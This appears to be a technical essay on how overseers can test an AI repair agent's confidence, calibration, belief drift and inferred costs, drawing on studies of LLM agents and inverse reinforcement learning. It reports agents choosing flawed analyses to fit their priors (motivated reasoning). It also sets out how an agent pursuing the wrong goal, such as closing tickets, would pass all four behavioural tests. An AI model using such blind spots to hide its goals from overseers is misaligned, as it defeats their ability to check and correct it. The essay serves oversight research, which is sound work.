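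Xu and colleagues conclude that safety depends on the agent's priors, and they recommend building agents that can't form the beliefs needed to justify unsafe actions. Permanent pessimism may be good when the action is deception, but for an ordinary repair it would recreate the dogmatic prior, and the agent would keep avoiding repair B after engineers had made it safe.

### Measuring the beliefs that models already hold

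*Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (Yang, 2026) studied beliefs that models already had. Yang first asked four agents which of two claims was more likely, for example that alcohol causes throat cancer or that COVID-19 vaccination does. To make sure the answers didn't depend on wording, Yang used nine versions of the question and three phrasings of each claim, and presented every pair in both orders. This made 162 comparisons each for medicine, election fraud and military forecasting.

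The agents then analysed artificial datasets in 1,800 runs. Within each subject, the datasets differed only in their labels. In the medical task, 20,000 records described people with or without an exposure, which was labelled alcohol use, vaccination or "Exposure X". The exposure caused cancer in these data. A correct analysis gave an odds ratio of about 1.8 to 1.9, meaning that exposure nearly doubled the odds of cancer. But agents could hide much of the effect by adjusting for clinic visits and medicines recorded after the exposure.

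Three of the four agents consistently concluded that the exposure was harmful when it was called alcohol, but not when it was called vaccination. GLM-5.2 found harm in 100% of alcohol runs and 12% of vaccination runs. In the other two subjects, agents' conclusions also leaned towards what they had thought more likely beforehand. GPT-5.6 Sol was a partial exception. Its yes-or-no conclusions stayed largely the same in medicine and military forecasting, but it showed a limited effect in the election task.

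This alone doesn't make the agents unreasonable, because different priors can justify different conclusions from the same evidence. But a prior shouldn't change how an agent measures the strength of the evidence. To test this, Yang created a second set of medical data in which the exposure was harmless but the same flawed adjustment made it look harmful. The table shows how often each agent chose the flawed analysis as its final answer.

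| Agent | Harmful, called alcohol | Harmful, called vaccination | Harmless, called alcohol | Harmless, called vaccination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6% | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 8% | 12% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 40% | 72% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

GLM-5.2 used this adjustment more for whichever label made the result fit its prior. If it had simply believed that vaccination data need the adjustment, it would have used it more for vaccination in both datasets. Gemini showed the same pattern, but less often. Opus 4.8 showed it only when the harm was real. In that case, it also kept searching longer for vaccination after finding the correct analysis, running 4.5 more commands on average, compared with 1.1 for alcohol. Yang describes this as suggestive evidence of motivated reasoning, in which an agent selects evidence to protect a conclusion.

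An agent that discounts a result because it expected a different one counts its prior twice. After a check that favors B by 4:1, the repair agent should move from 9:1 odds on A to 9:4, or 69%. If it halves that ratio because it expected A, it moves only to 9:2, or 82%. The overseer can make this error easier to spot by asking the agent to state the likelihood ratio separately from its prior.

Clearer instructions helped but didn't solve the problem. When Yang told GLM-5.2 to estimate the total causal effect, the gap between alcohol and vaccination fell from 88 percentage points to 72. It fell to 54 when the task also made clear that the visits and medicines came after the exposure.

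### Whose prior to judge by

Once the overseer knows the agent's prior, there is still the question of whether to judge the agent by that prior or by someone else's. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, argue for using the designer's, or a third party's. They define catastrophe using two reference values. The baseline value, V∅, is what the designer can expect if nobody deploys the agent. The orthogonal value, V⊥, is what the designer can expect from a course of events unrelated to human preferences. Performance V is catastrophic to degree η, a number between 0 and 1, if:

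V ≤ ηV⊥ + (1 − η)V∅

All three values are expectations, so they depend on a prior. Marklund and colleagues point out that the agent's prior is often a component the designer chose. This makes the prior part of what the evaluation is supposed to assess, so it can't also be the standard. For example, the dogmatic agent does perfectly when judged by its own prior.

The best argument for using the model's prior is that it may be based on more evidence. *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) compares two agents that search a grid for a single reward dispenser. One had a model that allowed for only one dispenser, so it could stop searching once it found the dispenser. The other treated each square independently, so it kept exploring and earned less. The first agent stopped too soon if judged by the second agent's beliefs. But the first agent's prior was good only because it was true of that grid.

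We can calculate how much the choice of prior matters for the repair agent. The table compares the agent's plan with the overseer's, which keeps checking until one cause leads by three results. Costs include checks and wrong repairs.

| | A causes 90% of failures | A causes 50% of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's plan | 6.6 | 18.8 |
| Overseer's plan | 11.2 | 11.2 |

The agent's plan takes less work if A causes more than about 75% of these failures. The agent and the overseer therefore only need to find out whether the true frequency is above 75%, and don't have to agree on a prior. The overseer's plan takes the same amount of work whatever the frequency is, so it is a reasonable choice when nobody has good records.

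An evaluator deciding whether to deploy an agent should start from the designer's prior, as Marklund and colleagues propose. To judge a single commitment, the evaluator should then update that prior on whatever evidence the agent had and can produce. If the agent really has seen hundreds of similar failures, ignoring them would mean judging it by a less informed standard. If it can't produce the cases, the evaluator should trust its 0.9 only as far as its past accuracy justifies.

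The argument from experience applies only to facts about the world, but the prior that Marklund and colleagues use also covers the designer's uncertainty about their own preferences. A model that has seen thousands of failures may know better than the designer how often A occurs, but this gives it no authority to decide how bad losing customer data would be.

### Training agents to notice what they don't know

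Ideally, an agent would act differently when its prior has little behind it. Bayes-optimal agents do so only when they can still learn something useful for later, and not in a one-off choice. Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, distinguish risk, where the probabilities are known, from ambiguity, where they aren't. An agent that is averse to ambiguity can hold several priors and choose the action whose worst expected result is best:

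value of action a = min over priors p of E_p[reward | a]

Suppose it is unclear whether the repair agent's prior should be 0.9 or 0.5. After one result for A, repairing has an expected loss of 2.7 under the higher prior and 20 under the lower one. Checking again has an expected loss of 4.0 under the higher prior and about 9.2 under the lower one. The agent checks again because checking has the lower expected loss in the worst case. As it gathers relevant records, the two priors move closer together and it no longer needs this extra caution.

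Grau-Moya and colleagues trained agents to behave similarly without giving them this rule. They first trained 20 networks, each with different random starting weights, to choose between two urns of coloured marbles. Green marbles earned a reward of 1, white 0 and red -1. The networks valued urns with familiar colours similarly but disagreed about urns with a new colour, so their disagreement indicated novelty.

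The researchers then trained another network to make the choice based on the average and the spread of the 20 valuations. This training included blue marbles, which the first networks had never seen. The test added yellow marbles, which were new to every network. The agent tended to avoid urns with yellow marbles if blue ones had lost money in training, and to choose them if blue ones had paid well. A similar experiment with agents collecting marbles in a small grid showed the same pattern. The cautious agents picked up fewer of the unfamiliar marbles but also did slightly worse at collecting the valuable ones.

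This method teaches agents to respond to new situations according to how earlier ones turned out, so an agent whose early surprises were pleasant may become reckless rather than cautious. It would also miss some bad priors, because disagreement among the networks can reveal unfamiliar inputs but may not reveal a change in how often each cause produces familiar ones. If a software update makes B a common cause of failures that look exactly as they did before, all 20 networks might still agree on A.

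### Checking the agent's 0.9

The overseer should first ask which cases the 0.9 came from, and whether they involved the same version of the service and the same initial symptoms as the present one. It also matters how someone determined the cause in each case. A ticket labelled A may only mean that somebody ran repair A and the service then recovered, which it might have done anyway. If the agent wrote the labels, its past habits may have shaped the records that now seem to support the 0.9. Cases are most useful when someone confirmed the cause independently, for example from the logs.

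Next, the overseer should ask for frequencies in a clearly defined reference class, a group of cases similar enough to serve as a guide. For example, the overseer could ask, "Of 100 failures with these symptoms on this version, how many does A cause?" Ideally, the overseer asks in a fresh session, before the agent has seen any check results, and varies the wording as Yang did. Yang's comparisons only rank claims, so the overseer needs to ask for numbers as well. If the answers range from 60 to 95, the agent doesn't have a stable prior of 0.9. The overseer should also try broader and narrower classes. A might cause 90% of failures across all services but only 60% on this one, in which case the agent's plan would be the more expensive of the two.

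The overseer can then compare the answer with records that the agent didn't select. Ten records are too few, but thirty well-matched ones can provide fairly good support for the agent's plan. If A really caused 75% of failures, nine or more of ten records would still be cases of A about 24% of the time. With thirty records, 27 or more would be cases of A only about 4% of the time.

Finally, the overseer should look for signs that the environment has changed since those cases. The overseer can start with new releases, suppliers and traffic patterns, but the diagnostic checks also provide evidence. If A causes 90% of failures, the first check should point to A in 74% of incidents. If A now causes half of them, that falls to 50%. Seeing only ten of the last twenty first checks point to A is about 14 times as likely if A causes half the failures as if it causes 90%. Longer investigations also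 suggest a change. The agent's average would rise from 1.9 checks to 3.1 if A caused half the failures, and to four if the cause were always an unconsidered one such as C.

The overseer can track both figures without waiting to learn whether each repair worked. But a check that has become less accurate could produce the same signs, so the overseer should test the check on faults with a known cause before attributing the signs to the prior.

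## Testing whether the confidence is earned

Good records of past failures can support the agent's 0.9 confidence, but many problems have no such records. The overseer can then test the confidence by examining the agent's behavior in four ways, each requiring more resources than the last. The overseer can count how often early commitments fail, track how the agent's probabilities change from check to check, offer it more evidence at different prices, or compare when it stops on problems with different stakes.

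### Counting failures among early commitments

The easiest test is to measure calibration, which is how closely the agent's stated confidence matches how often it is right. This requires only a log of the incidents in which the agent ran one check, got a result pointing to A and repaired A, along with the true cause of each. As before, 2.7% of these repairs fail if the agent's prior is right, and 20% fail if the overseer's is. One outcome can't show which prior is right, but the likelihood ratios of independent incidents multiply, so 50 cases are usually enough.

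| Failures in 50 | Probability if the agent's prior is right | Probability if the overseer's is right | Evidence favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.001% | Agent, 18,000 to 1 |
| 1 | 35% | 0.02% | Agent, 2,000 to 1 |
| 2 | 24% | 0.1% | Agent, 220 to 1 |
| 3 | 11% | 0.4% | Agent, 24 to 1 |
| 4 | 3.5% | 1.3% | Agent, 2.7 to 1 |
| 5 | 0.9% | 3.0% | Overseer, 3.3 to 1 |
| 6 | 0.2% | 5.5% | Overseer, 30 to 1 |

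Each extra failure shifts the evidence by a factor of 9. The test would leave much doubt only if there were four or five failures, and the chance of that is about 4% whichever prior is right. If the agent's prior is right, the agent will produce 50 such cases in about 68 incidents.

Fifty cases are less useful for ruling out priors between the overseer's and the agent's. If A causes 75% of failures, the two plans cost about the same and 7.7% of early commitments fail. The agent would then still have at most one failure in 50 about 9% of the time. So one failure in 50 rules out the overseer's 50:50 prior but doesn't prove that the agent's plan is cheaper. No failures would be more convincing, since at the same 7.7% rate that would happen only 2% of the time.

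If engineers step in whenever a commitment looks doubtful and the log doesn't record what the agent would have done, the remaining cases will make the agent look better than it is. Averages can also hide a problem. Suppose half of the cases come from an old version of the service, where 0.4% of repairs fail, and half from a new version, where 5% do. The overall rate is 2.7%, exactly as the agent claims, but the agent is overconfident whenever it repairs the new version.

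An agent can also be well calibrated without using all its evidence. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, describe a person who forgets everything except the latest signal and is still well calibrated. If A and B are equally common, an agent that always gives 80% to whichever cause the last check pointed to will be right 80% of the time, even though it ignores every earlier check. To catch this, the overseer has to look at how the agent's beliefs change.

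### Checking whether beliefs drift

An agent that reasons well can't expect its own probability to move in a particular direction. If it expected the next check to raise its 0.9 to 0.95 on average, it should already believe 0.95. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. The repair agent's belief has it, because the first check points to A with probability 0.74 and to B with probability 0.26:

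0.74 × 0.973 + 0.26 × 0.692 = 0.9

Augenblick and Rabin (2021) derived a test from this property. They measure movement by the squared change in the probability p, and uncertainty by p(1 − p), which is greatest at 50% and zero at certainty. For a Bayesian, the expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. In the repair example:

expected movement = 0.74 × (0.973 − 0.9)² + 0.26 × (0.692 − 0.9)² ≈ 0.015

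expected fall in uncertainty = 0.09 − (0.74 × 0.026 + 0.26 × 0.213) ≈ 0.015

The proof takes one line of algebra. If p is the belief before the check and p′ the belief after it, movement minus the fall in uncertainty equals (2p − 1)(p − p′). This difference is zero on average because p′ equals p on average. An agent therefore moves too much if it changes its mind a lot without becoming surer, and too little if it becomes very sure while hardly moving.

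The next table applies the test to one check under several habits of reasoning. The agent starts at 90% confidence in every row, and A actually causes 90% of failures in every row but the last.

| Agent | After a result for A | After a result for B | Average belief | Movement | Fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows Bayes' rule | 97.3% | 69.2% | 90.0% | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| Gives its prior half weight | 92.3% | 42.9% | 79.5% | 0.058 | −0.026 |
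| Halves the ratio of results for B | 97.3% | 81.8% | 93.3% | 0.006 | 0.032 |
| Never updates | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 0 | 0 |
| Follows Bayes' rule, but A causes half of failures | 97.3% | 69.2% | 83.3% | 0.024 | −0.030 |

The test detects whether an agent updates too much because it neglects its prior, or too little because it plays down unwelcome results. It also detects a bad prior, even if nobody ever learns the true causes, because the agent's belief falls by nearly 7 points on average after the first check.

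The agent that never updates passes the test, because a belief that never moves can't drift. If A does cause 90% of failures, the agent is also perfectly calibrated. Augenblick and Rabin note that an agent can also ignore individual signals without violating the test, since its beliefs then match those of someone who never received them. The overseer can easily catch this in the repair example, because they know that a check should change the odds by a factor of four and can look for that change. When nobody knows how strong the evidence is, the overseer needs to confirm separately that the agent responds to evidence at all.

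Excess movement is also uninformative when the starting belief is exactly 50%, because 2p − 1 is then zero and excess movement is zero whatever the agent does next. In that case, the overseer should look at the average change in belief, which would still reveal a tendency to drift towards A.

The test also needs a fair amount of data. Augenblick and Rabin suggest using it only when the squared movements add up to at least 3. At 0.015 per incident, an overseer who uses only first checks would need about 200 incidents. If the overseer also includes the true cause, as a final belief of 0 or 100%, the expected movement rises to 0.09 per incident, and about 33 incidents are enough. A single incident can never show that an agent is too stubborn because, as Augenblick and Rabin prove, for some sources of evidence a perfect Bayesian would very often become certain through a long series of tiny steps,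 with almost no squared movement in total.

Opposite errors may also cancel out. In sports betting markets, Augenblick and Rabin found that movement and uncertainty reduction were nearly equal overall, although prices overreacted early in events and underreacted later. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. An agent with the same tendency might pass if the overseer pooled checks that are right 60% of the time with checks that are right 95% of the time, so it is better to test each kind separately.

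### Measuring drift in language models

To apply these tests to a language model, an overseer must know what the model believes at each step. Asking for a probability works fairly well with strong models. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave each model 16 questions and decisions on each of 500 cases in three areas: kidney-disease screening, the deception game Werewolf, and the results of social-science experiments. They checked how well a single degree of belief could explain all 16 answers. For the best models, one stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. Weak models' stated probabilities predicted their decisions much less well.

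The overseer should ask the model within the same investigation, because a model's belief depends partly on the reasoning it has just written. Smolin and Wilder tested two models and found that the reasoning text explained about half of the variation in the probabilities a model gave for the same case. The overseer can copy the run at that point and ask the copy, which avoids influencing the original.

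He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, measured drift in six models: GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Llama 4 Scout and Maverick. The models forecast events, judged contested opinions from the forum r/ChangeMyView, and decided whether a conference should accept a paper. A judge model, GPT-4o, read their reasoning and assigned a probability to the belief expressed at each stage. The Martingale Score is the slope M in a regression of each change in belief on the belief before it:

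change in belief = M × earlier belief + constant + error

For a Bayesian, the score M should be zero. A positive score means high beliefs tend to rise relative to low ones, which the paper calls belief entrenchment. With step-by-step reasoning, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, task and prompt. It averaged 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper decisions and 0.103 for contested opinions. At 0.103, a belief of 90% gains about 8 points relative to a belief of 10% with each reasoning step. A prompt that encouraged critical thinking lowered the overall average only from 0.075 to 0.072. When two copies of a model debated the forecasting questions instead, no score differed reliably from zero.

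In forecasting, set-ups with scores further from zero had less accurate forecasts. At a score of about 0.04, forecasts were slightly worse than always answering 50%. For paper decisions, He and colleagues found no such link, which they attribute to noise in the decisions themselves. A positive score also doesn't prove that the final belief is too strong, because a model that starts out too cautious and becomes surer as it works through a problem would have one too.

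The models in that study reasoned about information they already had, whereas the repair agent receives new results. *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (2026) is therefore a closer comparison. Akke, Yang and colleagues had five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, choose experiments in chemistry, biology and materials science, and measured both drift and excess movement. Every model overreacted to new data. The first batch of results moved their beliefs about three times as much as later batches did, as if it had overwritten most of their earlier beliefs.

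Early commitment can therefore come from overreacting to evidence as well as from stubbornness. Suppose an agent gives A a 75% probability before the check and then counts the result twice. Its odds go from 3:1 to 48:1, or 98%, and it starts the repair. With correct updating, it would have reached 12:1, or 92.3%, which is below the stopping boundary of 94.9%.

Akke and colleagues also corrected an error in how others had used these measures. If the overseer's reading of a belief is too high by chance, the next reading will probably be lower, so even a perfect reasoner seems to overreact. When the reading errors are independent, the score of an agent whose true score is zero becomes:

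M = −(variance of reading errors) / (variance of true beliefs + variance of reading errors)

If readings are typically off by 5 points and beliefs vary by 20 points between cases, the score is −0.06, about as large as many of the scores in the earlier study but with the opposite sign. So this noise can't explain the entrenchment that He and colleagues found. The noise also raises the expected excess movement by twice the variance of the errors. Errors of 5 points add 0.005, a third of the movement the repair agent should show from one check.

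The score also requires starting beliefs that vary. If the agent gives A 90% at the start of every incident, the overseer can't calculate a slope and should look at the average change instead. A simpler version of the test doesn't require incidents. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) applies the martingale property to a model's successive answers, so that its belief shouldn't shift systematically as it keeps answering the same question. If the agent's probability rises from 90% to 95% merely because someone asks it several times, the overseer should trust neither number.

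### Offering evidence free and then at a price

The agent may not act on the probability it states. The overseer can test this by offering one more piece of evidence after the first check, after which the agent must choose a repair. The table shows the most the agent should give up for that evidence if its actual probability is the 97.3% it reports, and if it is 80%.

| Evidence on offer | Worth at 97.3% | Worth at 80% |
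|---|---|---|
| A check that is right 80% of the time | 0 | 0 |
| A check that is right 95% of the time | 0 | 15 |
| A check that is right 99% of the time | 1.7 | 19 |
| The true cause | 2.7 | 20 |

At 97.3% confidence in A, for example, repairing A immediately has an expected loss of 2.7. Following a check that is right 99% of the time reduces that loss by 1.7, to 1. The 95% check doesn't reduce it, because even a result for B would leave the odds at 36:19 in favor of A, and the agent would still repair A.

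The overseer should first offer the true cause for free, which by Good's theorem the agent has no reason to refuse, and then raise the price over several similar incidents until the agent declines. If a wrong repair loses 100, the highest price the agent accepts equals the percentage chance of error it is acting on. An agent that stops at about 3 is acting on roughly the 97% confidence it reports, while one that would pay 15 has overstated its confidence.

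Other patterns suggest carelessness. An agent that accepts every offer whatever the price is checking out of habit, as Qwen3-8B did when it retrieved documents almost regardless of the penalty. An agent that buys the 95% check while reporting 97.3% confidence hasn't worked out whether the result could change its decision. But this test can't replace the failure count, because an agent that sincerely holds a badly mistaken prior will still buy exactly the checks that its beliefs justify.

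The most an agent will pay to learn the true cause also depends on how much it wants to avoid a wrong repair. An agent that will pay up to 20 may be 80% confident and expect a wrong repair to cost 100, or 97.3% confident and expect it to cost 740. The 95% check helps to tell these cases apart. If both wrong repairs are equally costly, the check is valuable to an agent at 80% but worthless to one at 97.3%, however large the loss. The overseer can also change the stakes. Raising the cost of a wrong repair from 100 to 1,000 should increase the most the agent will pay tenfold.

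The wording of an offer can also distort the result. Smolin and Wilder presented the same decisions in three equivalent ways, as a probability threshold, as penalties for the two possible errors, and as a bet. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to act when the choice was a bet, while the strongest, such as GPT-5.6 Terra, showed almost no such effect. With a weaker model, the overseer should describe each offer in several ways before concluding anything about the model's beliefs. Accepting an offer must also set back something the agent is trying to achieve, such as by lowering its score or leaving less time for the repair, or the agent has no reason to decline.

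An agent may be willing to spend resources on evidence but bad at choosing it. In the experiments by Akke and colleagues, models mentioned exploring in 92% of their reasoning records, and they acted on that intention. But they kept choosing candidates close to those they had already tested, so they learned little. Telling them to explore made no difference. They did better with a statistical tool that estimated uncertainty, and better still when the list of past results was removed from the prompt, so that they could learn from the data only through the tool. The overseer should therefore first offer the agent specific evidence, to see whether it will spend resources to get it, and then let it choose among several checks, to see whether it picks a useful one.

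### Looking for costs that explain the agent's decisions

The price test requires the overseer to know what a wrong repair costs the agent. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy, 2020) presents a method that doesn't require that knowledge. Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's goal from its behavior. Most methods assume that the agent is optimal and look for the costs it is minimizing. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy first test whether any costs could explain when the agent stops and what it then chooses.

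*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) explains the idea, which comes from economists' work on shoppers. If a shopper buys basket X when they could have afforded basket Y, they apparently like X at least as much as Y. If they later buy Y when X would have been cheaper, no consistent preference explains both purchases, assuming they always prefer more to less. Sydney Afriat proved that some preference always fits the data if there are no such contradictions, either between two purchases or across a longer cycle of them.

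For stopping decisions, the stakes play the part of prices. The observer needs to know how common each cause is and to see the true cause and the chosen repair in many incidents, at two or more levels of stakes. The agent's prior, its checks and their cost must stay the same throughout. The observer doesn't need to see the results of the checks or know how accurate they are. The data fit an optimal agent if some set of losses satisfies two conditions:

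- No improving action switches. Among the incidents in which the agent chose repair A, choosing B every time would not have lowered the average loss, and the same holds for the incidents in which it chose B.
- No improving action cycles. Swapping the agent's plans among the levels of stakes would not have lowered the total loss.

If the observer also knows the average number of checks, the second condition becomes simpler. Let loss_m(n) be the expected loss from errors when the agent uses its plan for stakes n at stakes m, and let C_n be the average number of checks in that plan. With losses measured in units of the cost of one check, the condition for every pair of stakes m and n is:

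loss_m(m) + C_m ≤ loss_m(n) + C_n

Suppose the repair agent faces some incidents where a wrong repair costs 100 and others where it costs 10,000, and it uses the optimal plan in each. The table shows what each plan would cost at both levels, including the checks.

| | Short plan: 1.9 checks, 2.8% wrong | Long plan: 7.3 checks, 0.04% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong repair costs 100 | 6.6 | 14.7 |
| A wrong repair costs 10,000 | 279.5 | 18.7 |

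The agent passes because it uses each plan where that plan has the lower expected loss. If both kinds of wrong repair are equally bad, the short plan is better when the loss from a wrong repair is below about 400, and the long plan is better above that. An observer who didn't know the two losses could therefore infer that one is below about 400 and the other is above it. This estimate is very rough, and observing more levels of stakes would narrow it.

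If the agent runs more checks at one level of stakes than at another and still makes more mistakes of both kinds, no positive losses can justify its plan at the first level, because the other plan is better in every respect. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy require at least two levels with different losses, since a single level leaves no second plan to compare, just as a single purchase can't show that a shopper's choices are inconsistent.

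An agent can pass this test with mediocre plans or the wrong priorities, because the test compares its plans only with one another. An agent with two mediocre plans passes if it uses each where it does better than the other. An agent would also pass if it used the long plan when the loss from a wrong repair is 100 and the short plan when the loss is 10,000. The observer would infer that the agent treats the first mistake as more serious, so the overseer has to compare the inferred losses with the real ones. A bad prior can also distort the inferred losses. If A causes only half of failures but the agent believes it causes more, the agent may repair A quickly, and the observer may conclude that it assigns a low loss to repairing A by mistake.

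The amount of data is the main obstacle. With few incidents, an optimal agent may fail by chance, or a poor one may pass. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy bound the probability of a wrong verdict, assuming that the agent was equally likely beforehand to be optimal or not. For two causes, two levels of stakes and K incidents of each cause at each level, their bound for the test without check counts comes to:

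probability of a wrong verdict ≤ 8 exp(−εK/4)

Here ε is the smallest sum of squared changes in the observed frequencies of each repair that would reverse the verdict. Suppose the smallest such change is for the agent to repair A 10 percentage points less often, and B 10 points more often, for one cause at one level. Then ε is 0.02, and K has to be about 1,000 to bring the bound below 5%. Since B causes only one failure in ten, the overseer would need about 10,000 incidents at each level. Few services fail that often, so in practice this test requires simulated incidents.

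The inferred losses can be fairly precise with enough data. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy simulated an optimal agent at 100 levels of stakes, with 10 million runs at each, and recovered its losses to within about 5%. They achieved this accuracy at the best setting of a tuning parameter, which they could identify because they knew the true losses.

### How an agent with the wrong goal can pass

Suppose the agent knows these failures well but its goal is to close tickets, and so far a ticket has closed only when the service recovered. Its early commitments fail 2.7% of the time, as it predicts. Its beliefs don't drift, because it needs accurate beliefs about the cause to close the ticket. It gives up 2.7 to learn the true cause but refuses to give up 3, because a wrong repair keeps the ticket open. Its stopping decisions fit a cost function perfectly, but the losses the observer infers could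 equally be from the service staying down or the ticket staying open.

An agent with sound reasoning and the intended goal would produce the same data. All four tests measure how well the agent forms beliefs and acts on them, and an agent with a wrong goal can do both well. More incidents of the same kind wouldn't help, because we can't tell from behavior which of two goals an agent has if both always lead to the same action.

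## Telling a belief from a goal

An agent may start repairing A because it thinks A is the cause, or because it cares more about repairing A than about repairing B. The overseer sees only the choice, which depends on both the agent's belief and its goal. To find out whether the belief or the goal explains the choice, the overseer has to hold the other fixed.

### Probability multiplied by stakes

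So far, both wrong repairs have usually cost the same, but an agent may mind one mistake more than the other. Let L_A be its loss from missing A, which means repairing B when A is the cause, and let L_B be its loss from missing B. The agent prefers repair A when:

P(A) × L_A > P(B) × L_B

An agent that gives A a probability of 90% and loses 100 from either mistake has an expected loss of 90 from choosing B and 10 from choosing A. An agent that gives A only 50%, but loses 180 by missing A and 20 by missing B, has the same expected losses, so it makes the same choice. Even an agent that thinks B is much more likely can behave the same way if its loss from missing A is large enough. The table shows the weighted odds, which are the odds on A multiplied by L_A/L_B.

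| Probability of A | L_A/L_B | Weighted odds before a check | After a result for A | After a result for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 9:1 | 36:1 | 9:4 |
| 50% | 9 | 9:1 | 36:1 | 9:4 |
| 10% | 81 | 9:1 | 36:1 | 9:4 |

More evidence doesn't separate these agents. Each result multiplies all their odds by the same likelihood ratio, so agents shown the same results always agree on which repair to prefer. Changing the stakes by a known factor doesn't separate them either. If the overseer makes missing B twenty times as bad, the weighted odds before a check become 9:20 and all three switch to repair B. The overseer can try other factors and find that the switch happens at nine, but this reveals only the product of the odds and the stakes, not how much comes from each.

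The loss from checking does give a clue, because the agent incurs it whichever cause is true. If a check adds a loss of 2, the 90% agent repairs B only after seeing four more results for B than for A, while the 50% agent, with losses of 180 and 20, needs only three more. But the overseer can use this difference only by assuming that the agent minds the loss from checking equally under both causes, which is an assumption about its goal.

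Economists call this the problem of state-dependent utility, because the value of an outcome depends on which state of the world is true. Kenneth Arrow argued in 1974 that observed choices can't separate beliefs from tastes when this happens, and he deliberately assumed objective probabilities. Having the agent bet on the cause doesn't avoid the problem, because the probabilities inferred from someone's bets can depend on the currency of the prizes, as Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane showed in 1990. Suppose the repair agent bets at 9:1 on A when the prize is money. If the prize is instead spare server capacity, which is three times as useful to the agent when B is the cause, the agent will bet at only 3:1. Both sets of bets are consistent, and neither shows which prize is equally valuable to the agent under both causes.

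### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

An overseer can't solve the problem by choosing the simplest explanation, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe an agent as a reward function R and a planner p, which is whatever process turns the reward into behaviour. The pair fits the agent's policy π when p(R) = π. Their proof assumes that the observer already knows the whole policy, so watching the agent for longer can't help.

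Every reward function fits some planner, since a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the same policy. To see whether simplicity rules out such explanations, Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that generates it. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to compute the policy, so its program can't be much shorter than the policy's own. Several absurd pairs are hardly longer than that minimum:

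- The repair agent has no goal, and its planner produces its usual behaviour whatever the reward.
- It takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for doing exactly what it does.
- It takes whichever action has the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for doing exactly what it does.

We also can't use simplicity to tell a goal from its opposite. If the agent's behaviour fits a good planner that wants the service to work, it also fits a planner that wants the service to fail and always chooses the worst action for that goal. The two explanations differ only by a minus sign on the goal and another on the planner, so their programs are about equally long.

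This argument depends on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the correct explanation is very short. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without a formal proof, that the correct explanation of human behaviour is much more complicated than the absurd ones. They point to the details of human bias, such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. An artificial agent might reason more simply than a person, which would weaken this part of the argument but not the result about opposite goals.

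People often agree when they judge each other's goals and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what counts as a plausible goal or roughly rational behaviour, and that these can't come from observation alone. The overseer can reasonably assume that the repair agent isn't trying to fail and that it cares about some result of its actions. These assumptions rule out the absurd pairs, but the goal could still be either a working service or a closed ticket.

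### What more observation can settle

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call a reward function partially identifiable when behaviour rules out some possibilities but leaves more than one. Some of the remaining ambiguity is harmless. For example, doubling every reward doesn't change what the agent should do. Earlier work they review shows that combining several environments can reduce the ambiguity further, but those results assume that the observer knows how the agent turns its reward into actions.

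A wrong assumption about how an agent plans can produce a wrong conclusion about what it wants. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a student who starts writing a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The obvious explanation is that the student misjudged how long the work would take. An observer who assumes the student planned well would have to conclude that the student wanted to lose sleep and finish late.

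*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that when actions vary continuously, arbitrarily small errors in the assumed model of behaviour can cause almost arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. An overseer who infers the repair agent's losses from when it stops should therefore check how much those inferred losses change under slightly different assumptions about the agent's reasoning.

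Even if the overseer knows the agent's goal, the agent's behaviour in familiar situations may not show what it believes about a new situation. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. It has learned exactly how well each works in its training population. Doctors now want to use it for patients who take another drug that changes their blood pressure. Two models of the disease fit all the training data. In one, the first treatment helps 80% of the new patients and the second helps 20%. In the other, the figures are 40% and 80%. The AI could hold either model, so its past behaviour doesn't show which treatment it will choose.

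Bellot and colleagues calculate how far past behaviour narrows what the AI could believe about the first treatment's expected advantage. In principle, the AI could put that advantage anywhere from −1 to 1. The training data narrow the range to between −0.4 and 0.8.

They then suppose that the AI pursues its own idea of health instead of the intended medical marker. If its idea agrees with the marker at least 90% of the time when the marker indicates health, the range widens to between −0.64 and 0.82. If nobody knows how the two are related, the range returns to −1 to 1, and the past behaviour provides no information. Bellot and colleagues also prove that observing the AI in several suitable environments can narrow the range. The overseer should therefore vary the situation deliberately instead of collecting more ordinary incidents.

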